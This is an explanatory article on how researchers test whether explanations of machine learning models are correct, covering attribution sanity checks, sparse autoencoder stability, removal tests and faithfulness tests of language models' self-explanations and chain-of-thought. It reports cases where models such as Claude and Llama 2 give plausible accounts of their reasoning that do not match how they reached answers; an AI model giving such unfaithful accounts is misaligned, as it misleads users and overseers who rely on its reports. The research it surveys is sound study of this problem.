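# Computational checks as evidence that an explanation of a machine learning model is correct

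## What makes an explanation correct, and what stands in for correctness?

Machine learning models learn their behaviour from data, and the result is usually a very large collection of numbers that no person wrote and nobody can understand just by reading them. Researchers in explainable AI, also called interpretability research, try to describe how these models work in terms a person can follow. The explanations they produce might list the words that mattered for a decision, for example, or label an internal part of the model.

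An explanation can be wrong, so researchers look for evidence that theirs are right. Some run human-subject evaluations, in which they study what people understand or decide with the explanation's help. Others run computational checks, meaning any tests of an explanation that need no human subjects. How strongly a good score on such a check supports an explanation depends on what the score measures.

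### Three kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives each part of the input, such as a word or a pixel, a number for its importance. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a well-known attribution method, with the example of a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. LIME lists "sneeze" and "headache" as counting towards flu and "no fatigue" as counting against it, each with a weight. To find the weights, it makes many copies of the input with some parts removed, runs the model on every copy, and fits a weighted sum to the outputs. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. Researchers often draw such weights as a heat map, with the important words or pixels in a strong colour.

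Another kind of explanation describes a part of the model itself. A neural network consists of many small units, called neurons, and each neuron produces a number, its activation, for each input. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that develops the language model Claude, describes activations as the long lists of numbers between the words that go into a language model and the words that come out. Anthropic found that labeling neurons one by one works poorly because each neuron plays a part in many concepts, each of which is spread across many neurons.

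The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to get round this. It is a small separate network that learns to represent one layer's activations with a few active units out of many, and to rebuild the original activations from those few. Researchers hope each unit will stand for one concept. They call these units features, but in feature attribution a "feature" is a piece of the input, so the term "SAE feature" avoids confusion. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic found an SAE feature that activates when the model processes a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. The explanation here is the short description, "mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge".

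A self-explanation is a language model's own written account of why it gave an answer. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude how it had worked out that 36 + 59 is 95, and it described the method taught in school of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. When they traced the computation inside the model, they found two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum roughly and one that worked out the last digit precisely, which the model combined to get the answer. A maths teacher would accept Claude's explanation, but if the tracing is right, it is a false account of how the model got the answer.

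### Correct, plausible, helpful

Correctness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's behaviour. Much of the literature calls it faithfulness or fidelity. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is correct. An explanation is helpful if people do some task better with it than without it, which is a separate claim from its being correct or plausible.

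Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that many papers do not clearly separate correctness from plausibility, and that most never name the one they are testing. They also give a hypothetical case that shows how correctness, plausibility and usefulness differ. A system shows its user a heat map over the input text along with the model's output. The heat map marks random content words when the output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Only the heat maps over content words look plausible, so a user who judges outputs by the plausibility of their heat maps will accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. The heat maps are therefore very useful, but none of them is correct, because the marks are random and have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

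The case is artificial, since whoever built the system would have to know which outputs were right, and Jacovi and Goldberg admit that it is extreme. But a weaker version is enough for their argument. If explanations look even slightly better when the model is right, users will perform better, whether or not the explanations reflect the model's reasoning. The harm comes when someone relies on an explanation as an account of that reasoning. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but incorrect explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that situation.

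### The missing answer key

To check an explanation against the right answer, a researcher would need to know what actually drives the model, and nobody knows this for an ordinary trained model. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people understood the model well enough to judge the explanation, they would not need the explanation. For much the same reason, nobody can collect a set of correct explanations to compare new ones against.

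Researchers can know the correct explanation in advance, but only if they set up the case deliberately. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photos, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photos, the classifier answered "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. The team therefore knew that the correct explanation was the snow, though a reviewer who scored explanations by how sensible they look would mark it down. Seeing this explanation also seems to have helped people spot the problem. The team showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning, first without explanations and then with them. The number who mentioned snow as a possible factor rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted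 the classifier fell from 10 to 3. The sample is small, as the team says, and the students saw the same photos twice, so the second look may account for part of the change.

A planted rule provides a known correct explanation for one deliberately bad classifier, but not for the models people want explained. Ribeiro and colleagues also compared LIME's output with models simple enough to read directly, such as small decision trees. This test has the same limit, because models that people can read directly are the ones that least need explaining.

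Another approach is to have people supply the correct answers. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, describe a common version in which annotators outline the object in a photo, and a heat map scores well if it covers the outlined area. This measures whether the heat map shows where a sensible model ought to look, which may differ from where the actual model looks. The husky classifier relies on snow, so the correct explanation would fail this test because the snow lies outside the outline of the dog.

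The evidence that Claude's explanation of its own arithmetic is wrong is not conclusive, because it comes from tracing, which is another method of explanation. Anthropic warns that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. A check of outputs alone would pass Claude's explanation even if it is wrong, because the school method Claude describes and the two parallel paths found by tracing both give 95.

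Correctness is also a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that only a complete description of the model could be completely faithful, so they aim for local fidelity, where the explanation matches the model's behaviour on inputs close to the one in question. Jacovi and Goldberg want the field to ask how faithful a method is, on which tasks and for which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

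In practice, researchers use a proxy, a quantity they measure in place of the one that matters because it is easier to obtain. Proxies are common in science, and many are fine. To see how one can fail, suppose a primary school wants to know how well its pupils read, and measures their feet. The measurement is quick and reliable, meaning that repeating it gives the same score. Across the whole school, foot length even tracks reading ability, because older children have bigger feet and read better. Within a single class, where the children are all about the same age, it would be almost useless for finding out who needs help. Foot length lacks validity as a test of reading, meaning that it does not measure what the school says it measures, and measuring more carefully would not fix this.

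### Evaluation with people and without

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts the ways of evaluating explanations into three levels, according to who takes part and what they do.

In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task, or a shortened version of it, with the help of the explanations. For example, doctors diagnose patients using explanations designed for doctors, or evaluators test whether students who received homework hints do better on a later test. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much human-written explanations would have helped.

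Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and simpler tasks. Participants might see two explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, even if that output is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and work out what must change to get a different output.

Functionally grounded evaluation involves no human participants. The researcher chooses and computes a formal proxy for how good an explanation is, such as how few inputs it uses. Computational checks are a form of this evaluation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim consider most appropriate once human studies have validated the proxy.

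The doctors' study measures whether explanations help, and the random heat maps from Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment could do very well in it. The three levels therefore don't rank evaluations by how well they test correctness. Doshi-Velez and Kim care most about whether explanations serve people in real tasks, while Jacovi and Goldberg want people's opinions of an explanation kept out of any test of its correctness. They disagree about what evaluation is for, but both positions accommodate forward simulation, which Jacovi and Goldberg describe as a way to measure fidelity when the explanation cannot make predictions by itself. A participant uses the explanation to predict the model's output, and researchers compare the prediction with the actual output, so nobody has to judge whether the explanation seems good.

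*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) divides explanation quality more finely, into twelve properties. It separates correctness ("nothing but the truth") from completeness ("the whole truth"), so an explanation can be correct even if it covers little. Consistency means that identical inputs get identical explanations. For methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs, it also means that two models with the same outputs for all inputs get the same explanations. Continuity means that similar inputs get similar explanations. Coherence is the paper's term for plausibility, the fit between an explanation and what people already believe. Most of the other properties concern things such as an explanation's length, format and relevance to the user.

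Each property on this list therefore needs its own evidence. An experiment showing that a method is consistent does not show that its explanations are correct.

### What researchers accept as evidence

Mohseni and colleagues reviewed 226 papers from machine learning, visualization and human-computer interaction. In discussing computational measures, they remark that machine learning researchers often treat "consistency in explanation results, computational interpretability, and qualitative self-interpretation" as evidence that an explanation is correct. Nauta and colleagues list roughly the same consistency property separately from correctness. Computational interpretability seems to mean whatever numerical analysis can establish about an explanation. Qualitative self-interpretation means that the researchers, who have the most to gain from a favourable answer, look at their own results and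 find that they make sense, which is a judgement of plausibility.

Mohseni and colleagues cite four papers for this remark but give no count, so it identifies a habit without establishing how widespread the habit is. Nauta and colleagues counted something similar. Of 312 conference papers that introduced an explanation method between 2014 and 2020, one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that look reasonable, and one in five included a study with users. Mohseni and colleagues propose using computational checks alongside studies with users, not in place of them. In their framework, researchers check the explanation algorithm first and bring in users afterwards, because an unreliable explanation would spoil every later result.

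"Self-interpretation" has since gained another sense, in which a model describes its own internal states. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* describes how researchers at Anthropic train Claude to translate its activations into readable text. Unlike the self-explanation about carrying the 1, which was an ordinary reply to a question, this text is produced from the activations themselves, and researchers need to check whether it describes them accurately. Both senses apply when a researcher reads a model's description of its own activations, finds it convincing, and counts that as evidence.

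## Is an explanation right if it is stable or agrees with others?

Suppose a researcher explains an image classifier with an edge detector, which marks the places in a photo where brightness changes sharply. Given a photo of a bird, it draws the bird's outline. The outline is the same every time, and adding a little noise to the photo hardly changes it. It also looks sensible, since the classifier ought to be using the bird. But the edge detector uses only the photo, so it would draw the same outline for a classifier that recognises birds, one that responds only to the sky behind them, and an untrained one.

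Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that the heat maps from some common attribution methods look strikingly like the output of an edge detector. An edge detector doesn't use the model, so its output stays the same however the model changes. An explanation can therefore be stable and have nothing to do with the model. Whether consistency is evidence that an explanation is correct depends on what the researcher changed and what stayed the same.

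### Five kinds of consistency

The simplest comparison is between repeated runs of one method on the same model and input. LIME removes parts of the input at random, so two runs can produce different weights. If the weights differ a lot, the two runs can't both be accurate, and a user who sees only one of them can't tell how much of it is due to chance. But a researcher can make the runs agree by fixing the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, which doesn't make the explanation more correct.

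Researchers also compare explanations for nearly identical inputs, typically by adding a little noise to an input and measuring how much the explanation changes. A large change is a reason to doubt the explanation if the model processes both inputs in the same way. But changing a few pixels can switch a classifier's output from "husky" to "wolf", and then a correct explanation may have to change too. Nauta and colleagues cite work by Nie and colleagues showing that researchers should check that the model's output has stayed the same before comparing explanations.

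Two models can be built differently and still give the same output for every input. Explanations of which inputs affect the output should then match, because the models do not differ in that respect. A match could be a mistake, however, if the explanations describe how the models work inside. For example, carrying the 1 and Claude's two parallel paths for addition give the same sums, but correct explanations of them would differ.

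Retraining can change what a model relies on, so a correct explanation may change too. Suppose every wolf in a set of training photos stands on snow among pine trees. One training run might produce a classifier that relies on the snow, and the next might produce one that relies on the trees. Both would do well on similar photos. A correct method should explain the two classifiers differently, and a method that outlines the wolf both times would be consistent but wrong. Nauta and colleagues describe a paper by Tseng and colleagues that scores explanations by how much they overlap across retrained models. Such a score penalises a correct method whenever retraining changes what the model relies on. To interpret the score, a researcher would have to know already whether the models work alike, which the explanations were meant to show.

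Researchers can apply different explanation methods to the same model and input. Agreement is reassuring if the methods tend to fail in different ways. Disagreement may mean that one of them is wrong, or that they measure different things.

### One function, two explanations

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built two networks that were guaranteed to give the same answers. They trained the first on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. For the second, they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer to cancel the change. A neuron in that layer computes *w·x + b*, where *x* is its inputs, *w* is its weights and *b* is a constant called the bias. If the inputs shift by *m*, changing the bias to *b − w·m* keeps the result the same.

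A neuron with one input, a weight of 2 and a bias of 0 computes 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1 for a pixel of 0.5. After the shift, the pixel is −0.5 and the new bias is 2, so the neuron still computes 2 × (−0.5) + 2 = 1. Everything after the first layer is unaffected, and both networks classified 98.3% of the digits correctly.

Several attribution methods start from the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. In the example, the gradient is 2 for both networks, and the plain gradient maps in the experiment were identical. Another method multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. In the example, this gives 1 before the shift and −1 after it, and in the experiment the method's maps changed although the network's answers had not. Integrated gradients, which measures importance relative to a reference image, failed with a reference of all zeros. It passed with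 a black reference, because the value for black shifts along with the image. When the team added a checkerboard pattern instead of a uniform shift, the black reference failed too, and the checkerboard showed up in the heat map.

Kindermans and colleagues define input invariance as the requirement that an explanation be as sensitive to a transformation of the input as the model is. Failing this requirement is good reason to distrust a map, but it doesn't prove the map wrong. After the shift, zero means white instead of black, so a method with an all-zero reference compares the digit with a white image rather than a black one. Both maps might be reasonable for their own comparisons, but a user who sees only the map can't tell which comparison it shows.

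Passing the test shows even less about whether an explanation is correct. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works backward through the network, gave identical maps for the two networks. An edge detector would also have passed the uniform version of the test, because subtracting 1 from every pixel doesn't move any edges.

### Randomising the model

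Adebayo and colleagues ran the reverse test, changing the model drastically and checking whether the explanation changed too. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the new heat map with the original at each stage. They ran the test on Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photos, and on smaller networks for images of digits and clothes.

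The gradient maps changed, and so did the maps from GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer to mark broad regions of the image. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, and from a combination of it with GradCAM, did not change no matter how much of the network the team damaged.

Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input were harder to judge. With a photo of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still visible after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomized. Both methods multiply by the input, so the bird shows through even if the gradient is noise, and someone judging by eye would probably have passed them. Ranking the pixels by importance also gave similar orders before and after, as long as the ranking ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the answer. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers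 were randomized.

Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels in the training data and trained networks until they had memorised the shuffled labels, with over 95% accuracy on the training images but no better than chance on new ones. Explanations of these networks should look different from explanations of networks trained on the correct labels. Yet for a handwritten 0, Guided Backpropagation still gave positive importance to most of the digit. They compare this to randomly reassigning the diagnoses of CT scans. If the explanation stayed the same, it can't have explained how scans relate to diagnoses.

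Adebayo and colleagues use a network with a single convolutional layer, which slides a small filter across the image, to show why a method that runs through the network can behave like an edge detector. The gradient at a pixel depends on which units around it are active. In a flat patch, the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is uniform. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, and the gradient changes with it. Edges therefore appear in the map whether the filter is trained or random.

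For anyone who wants to know what the model learned, failing the test is strong evidence against a method, but passing it is only weak evidence in favour. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents passing as a necessary condition, and Nauta and colleagues add that it is not sufficient. For example, a program could use the network's weights as the seed for a picture of random dots. It would pass because the picture would change completely whenever the weights did, even though every picture would be meaningless.

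*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later applied the test to eight methods and dropped the multiplication by the input from several of them, including integrated gradients. Every method that left the gradients unmodified then responded to the random weights, which fits the idea that the multiplication had kept the bird visible. The paper also tracked two scores as more layers were randomised. Infidelity, which measures how badly a map accounts for changes in the output when the input changes, rose significantly from the second or third randomised layer. Max-sensitivity, a stability score that measures how much the map changes when the input changes slightly, hardly changed. A researcher who relied on max-sensitivity alone would not have noticed that the network had lost most of what it had learned.

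*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) raised a different objection, that the choice of task can distort the result. If a photo contains a single object on a plain background, maps from trained and random networks may look alike because there is little else to highlight. The paper therefore put several objects in one image and trained networks for different tasks, such as naming the digit or naming the shape. This also tests whether explanations differ when models work differently, as they should in the example of the snow and the pine trees. The maps did differ, highlighting whichever object determined the label, and they also looked different from those of a random network. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed, so this version of the test gave no reason to prefer either.

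The paper does not dispute that a method independent of the model is useless for explaining it. But if Guided Backpropagation can fail this test on one task and pass it on another, the result depends on the task as well as the method.

The original randomisation test remains in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran it on a new image classifier, found low similarity between maps before and after randomisation, and concluded that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". Low similarity can't establish that, because maps of random dots would have scored just as well. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, noting that an explanation that misrepresents the model may mislead users however stable it is. Researchers studying sparse autoencoders have also adopted random networks as a control.

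### When attribution methods disagree

If no single method can show that its own explanations are correct, it is natural to try several and see whether they agree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 said they almost always compare methods this way, and 21 said they had often found that methods disagreed. Most cared about which features ranked highest, their order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. Almost all thought raw importance values could not be compared between methods.

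Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement is stricter and counts only the features that both explanations put in the same position. They compared six methods (LIME, the similar KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods) on tables of personal data, news text and photos.

The methods disagreed severely on the news text, where rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. Feature agreement looked better on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, but COMPAS has only seven features, so any two lists of five must share at least three, and the score could not have fallen below 0.6. On photos, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked regions of the image in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. But the correlation between integrated gradients and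 SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, was 0.001 across individual pixels.

Disagreement on this scale means that a user can't take any one map as *the* explanation, but it doesn't show that most of the maps are wrong. For example, a credit model might subtract 5 points for each missed payment and add 1 point for each year in a job. For an applicant with no missed payments and ten years in a job, the gradient ranks missed payments first, because one more would lower the score by 5 points. Gradient-times-input ranks years in the job first, because they contributed 10 points and missed payments contributed none. The methods disagree even though the model is completely transparent, and each is right about something. The applicant can use the gradient to see what to avoid, and gradient-times-input to see where the score came from.

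The same simple models help explain why some methods agree. Adebayo and colleagues show that for any model that is just a weighted sum of its inputs, SmoothGrad gives the same result as the gradient, and integrated gradients reduces to a form of gradient-times-input. These are the two pairs that consistently agreed in Krishna and colleagues' tests on tabular data. Much of their agreement may therefore come from the algebra of the methods, and agreement of that kind is not independent confirmation that an explanation is right.

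LIME and KernelSHAP both run the model on altered copies of the input. If blanking out regions of a photo makes the classifier behave oddly, both methods can make the same error, and their correlation of 0.90 can't rule it out. Agreement between one of them and a gradient method would be better evidence, because gradient methods don't blank anything out. Nauta and colleagues classify agreement between methods as a test of coherence, not of correctness.

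Agreement between explanation methods is even weaker evidence if developers have aimed for it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds this agreement to a model's training objective, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. This might make models easier to explain, but the developers can no longer cite the agreement as independent confirmation that the explanations are right.

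When explanation methods conflict, practitioners have little basis for choosing between them. In an online study by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of responses showed that people either used arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

### Sparse autoencoders trained twice

Researchers can retrain a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without changing the language model it helps explain, so any difference comes from the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same data in the same order for both and changed only the random seed for the starting weights.

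An SAE's features come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose had to pair up the features of the two SAEs. Each feature has one list of numbers for detecting it in the activations and another for writing it back. For each kind of list, they found the pairing that made the lists as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For a larger SAE on Meta's Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

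The unmatched features were often easy to interpret. One seemed to respond to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1 on a test of how well the description picks out text that activates the feature. The closest feature in the other SAE responded to small groups of characters inside longer words.

This is evidence against the idea that one SAE could list all the concepts in a model, and Paulo and Belrose suggest treating SAE features as a useful way of dividing up the activations instead. It is weaker evidence that any individual feature is wrong. A language model may contain far more concepts than an SAE has units, so two SAEs could each learn a correct but partial list. They could also describe the same thing in different terms, just as two surveyors could give different but correct coordinates for the same tree if one measured north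 and east from a gate and the other measured north-east and north-west.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, an older language model, and measured how often each feature recurred. The average was about 75%, with many features recurring in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. Removing unstable features harmed the reconstruction less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. But together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, so the SAEs seem to have divided the same region differently. A claim about that region could therefore hold across runs even if a claim about one of its features would not.

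Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should measure consistency routinely and can increase it greatly with the right design. They also make the best case for treating it as evidence of correctness. They generated artificial data from 16 known features, with three active at a time, and trained SAEs on it with different seeds. During training, the SAEs' agreement with each other tracked their agreement with the true features. A TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of its strongest units, reached a similarity of 0.97 with the true features, against 0.63 for a standard design.

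The artificial SAEs had a large advantage, however, because they had exactly as many units as there were true features, and the TopK version also had the correct number active at once. Nobody knows either number for a real language model. Song and colleagues still reached an average similarity of 0.80 on real activations, but this can't be compared with Paulo and Belrose's 30%, which counts pairs above a threshold. Unlike Song and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose saw more overlap from standard SAEs than from TopK ones.

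Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that, under several conditions, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data will approach the same features as one trained on all of it as the data grows. The demanding condition is that the training objective has a single best set of features, apart from their order. Even if the conditions hold, the SAEs approach the features that best rebuild activations from a few units, and the language model may not use those features.

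Their experiments also show that two SAEs can reconstruct activations about equally well but share few features. On Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) reconstructed activations nearly as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its features strictly matched the larger run's. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, finds that often fewer than half of SAE features persist across seeds and recommends that researchers report stability alongside reconstruction error. That would help readers discount features that are accidents of one training run. Researchers would still have to test the remaining features against the language model's behaviour to find out whether the model uses them.

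## Is an explanation right if the model behaves as it says?

If a heat map marks "brilliant" as the main reason a classifier called a film review positive, the classifier should be less sure of its answer without that word. Researchers can check this with a removal test, in which they delete the word and run the classifier again. The test compares an explanation with the model's behaviour rather than with another explanation, so a picture of random dots should do badly on it, however stable the picture is.

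### Deleting the important inputs

A removal test starts from the model's answer *ŷ* to an input *x*, and from *p(ŷ | x)*, the probability the model gives that answer. The researcher takes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, say the top five words, deletes them and runs the model on the rest. The score is the drop in probability:

comprehensiveness = *p(ŷ | x)* − *p(ŷ | x without the top words)*

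A large drop suggests that the model needed those words. A companion test keeps the top words and deletes everything else:

sufficiency = *p(ŷ | x)* − *p(ŷ | the top words alone)*

A small difference is good here, because it means the top words are enough to produce the answer. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, credits both scores to DeYoung and colleagues and describes them as widely adopted. It also lists cruder versions that record only whether the answer changes.

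Suppose a classifier gives a review a 95% probability of being positive if it contains "brilliant", "moving" or both, and 50% otherwise. An explanation of its output for "a brilliant, moving film" names "brilliant". The explanation is right, because that word alone is enough to raise the probability to 95%. But deleting "brilliant" leaves "moving", so the probability stays at 95%, and comprehensiveness, the drop in probability when the named word is deleted, is 0.95 − 0.95 = 0. An explanation that named "film", which has no effect on the classifier's output, would get the same score.

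A sufficiency test works well here, since "brilliant" alone still gives 95%. It works less well if a classifier needs "not" and "bad" together to call a review positive. An explanation that names "not" would fail the test because "not" alone won't produce that answer, even though the classifier depends on the word.

Deleting "brilliant" and "moving" together lowers the probability by 0.45, so a researcher who tried combinations of words would discover the backup, but a 20-word sentence has over a million combinations. One compromise is the Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that averages a word's effect over combinations of the other words. Adding "brilliant" raises the probability by 0.45 if "moving" is absent and has no effect if "moving" is present, so the Shapley value of "brilliant" is 0.225. "Moving" also gets 0.225, and the two values add up to the full 0.45. SHAP, the family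 of attribution methods that includes KernelSHAP, estimates these values from a sample of combinations.

### Unnatural inputs

Deletion also creates inputs unlike any the model learned from. "A, film" isn't grammatical English, and few photos have a grey square where the bird's head should be. The model may lose confidence because the input is strange, regardless of what it relied on before. Even an edge detector could do well on a deletion test, since a classifier may classify any photo poorly once its edges are gone.

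*ICE* (2026) makes this objection to the standard benchmark for removal tests on text. It adds that the benchmark reports raw scores without statistical tests, so a sufficiency of 0.62 might be noise. *ICE* compares the highlighted words with randomly chosen ones. In its film review example, a gradient method highlights "a" and "movie", which did worse than random words in every trial. This comparison accounts for the damage that deleting any few words would do, but it can't fully account for differences between words. Deleting a verb, for example, usually damages a sentence more than deleting an adjective.

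The amount of text that remains can also affect the result of a removal test. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) examines softer removal tests, in which each word's importance score sets its chance of being kept. Methods that give higher importance scores on average may keep more words, and so look better without ranking the words any better. Baer and colleagues note that removal scores also depend on how the researcher alters the inputs, and measure a mix of correctness, completeness and brevity. A higher removal score doesn't show whether an explanation helps people understand the model.

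In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain, a way round the problem of unnatural inputs. They rank the pixels of every training and test image with an attribution method, replace the top-ranked share with a uniform colour, and train a new network on the altered images. The new network's training data includes such gaps, so they are no longer unfamiliar inputs. If its accuracy still falls a long way, the missing pixels held information that the rest of the image couldn't replace. By this test, several popular methods were no better than choosing pixels at random.

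Remove-and-retrain uses a new network to judge an explanation of the old one. If someone deletes the snow from the images and retrains the classifier that used it to tell wolves from huskies, the new network can learn to use the animals' faces and do just as well. The explanation "snow" then gets a poor score, although it was right about the original classifier. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the label. If a method removes the whole bird, the new network can learn to recognise a bird-shaped hole. Remove-and-retrain therefore tests which pixels hold information about the label that is hard to find elsewhere, and the original network may not have used those pixels.

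### Asking the model which words mattered

Researchers can ask a language model which words were decisive, then test this self-explanation by removing those words. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) applies this test to chat models. In the film review version, the model first classifies a review. It then lists the words whose removal would make the sentiment impossible to determine, and a program replaces each with a marker for redacted text. In a fresh session, the model classifies the redacted review and may answer "positive", "negative", "neutral" or "unknown". The explanation passes if the model can no longer determine the sentiment.

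The team also had models redact the text themselves and write counterfactuals, which are small edits meant to reverse the answer. In one example, Llama 2 rejected a CV for a senior software job. When asked for a minimal edit that would get a yes, it changed a biology degree to a computer science degree. In a new session, it accepted the edited CV. The session must be new, or the model might accept the CV only because its context includes the request for a yes.

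The experiment covered two sizes each of Llama 2 and Falcon and one of Mistral, all models from 2023. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, answered two sets of multiple-choice questions about short passages, and judged whether one text follows from another. Madsen and colleagues discarded every case the model had classified wrongly, because a model that misclassified a positive review as negative could otherwise pass the counterfactual check without changing a word.

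No kind of explanation passed for every model and task. The counterfactuals from the larger Llama 2 passed consistently only for film reviews. Its lists of important words passed on the simpler set of questions and on judging whether one text follows from another, but not on the other tasks. For film reviews, Llama 2 did best with counterfactuals, Mistral with word lists and the larger Falcon with redaction. Rewording the prompts made little difference to the larger Llama 2, the model the team tested this on, so the failures don't seem to be caused by the wording. Madsen and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't trust self-explanations in general. *Mind the Gap*, a later study of models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, likewise found that the edits a model offers to reverse its answer don't always reverse it.

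The passes are harder to interpret than the failures. Madsen and colleagues point out that a model could pass by redacting the entire text, although they didn't see this happen. A model could also pass because redaction marks make it cautious, so it answers "unknown" whichever words they cover. The team found that mentioning redaction in the prompt hardly changed accuracy on intact texts, but ruling out such caution would require a comparison with randomly redacted words, like the one in *ICE*.

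A model can also pick the right words without any insight into itself. Most people could say which words make "a brilliant, moving film" a positive review. If the model classifies reviews much as people do, and has learned from people's writing which words matter to them, its list will pass the check. Madsen and colleagues accept this and would still count the explanation as correct. That seems reasonable for a claim about which words the answer depends on, but passing the check gives no reason to trust the model's explanations on questions where its behaviour differs from a person's.

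In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) use a second language model to rewrite the question instead of leaving blanks in it. Each rewrite changes one concept, such as a patient's age, and still reads naturally. They estimate how much each concept affects the tested model's answer, and compare the result with the concepts that the model's explanation implies were important. Rewriting avoids unnatural inputs much better than deletion does, though it may change more than the researcher intended.

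### Correct or merely self-consistent?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests of this kind measure self-consistency, the agreement between a model's explanation and its other outputs, rather than correctness. A correct explanation reflects the process that produced the answer, but the tests only compare the model's outputs on specially designed inputs and do not examine that process. A model might use one set of weights to produce its answers and an entirely separate set to write its explanations, and its outputs could still be consistent with each other.

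The argument also covers tests of chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. The main tests that Parcalabescu and Frank discuss work as follows:

| Test | What the researcher does | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits | Inserts words into the question | The answer stays the same, or the explanation mentions the new words |
| Biasing features | Adds a hint, such as the user's own guess | The answer stays the same, or the reasoning mentions the hint |
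| Early answering | Cuts the reasoning short | The answer changes |
| Filler tokens | Replaces the reasoning with dots | The answer changes |
| Adding mistakes | Puts an error into the reasoning | The answer changes |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the start of the reasoning | The answer stays the same |

The argument is convincing for explanations of how a model reached its answer, such as Claude's account of carrying the 1. It is less convincing when the explanation is a claim about behaviour. "I would have said yes if the degree had been in computer science" is true if the model says yes to the edited CV, regardless of how it computes that answer. But a user will probably also take it to mean that the biology degree was *the* reason for the rejection. One successful edit can't show that, because an extra year of experience might also have changed the answer.

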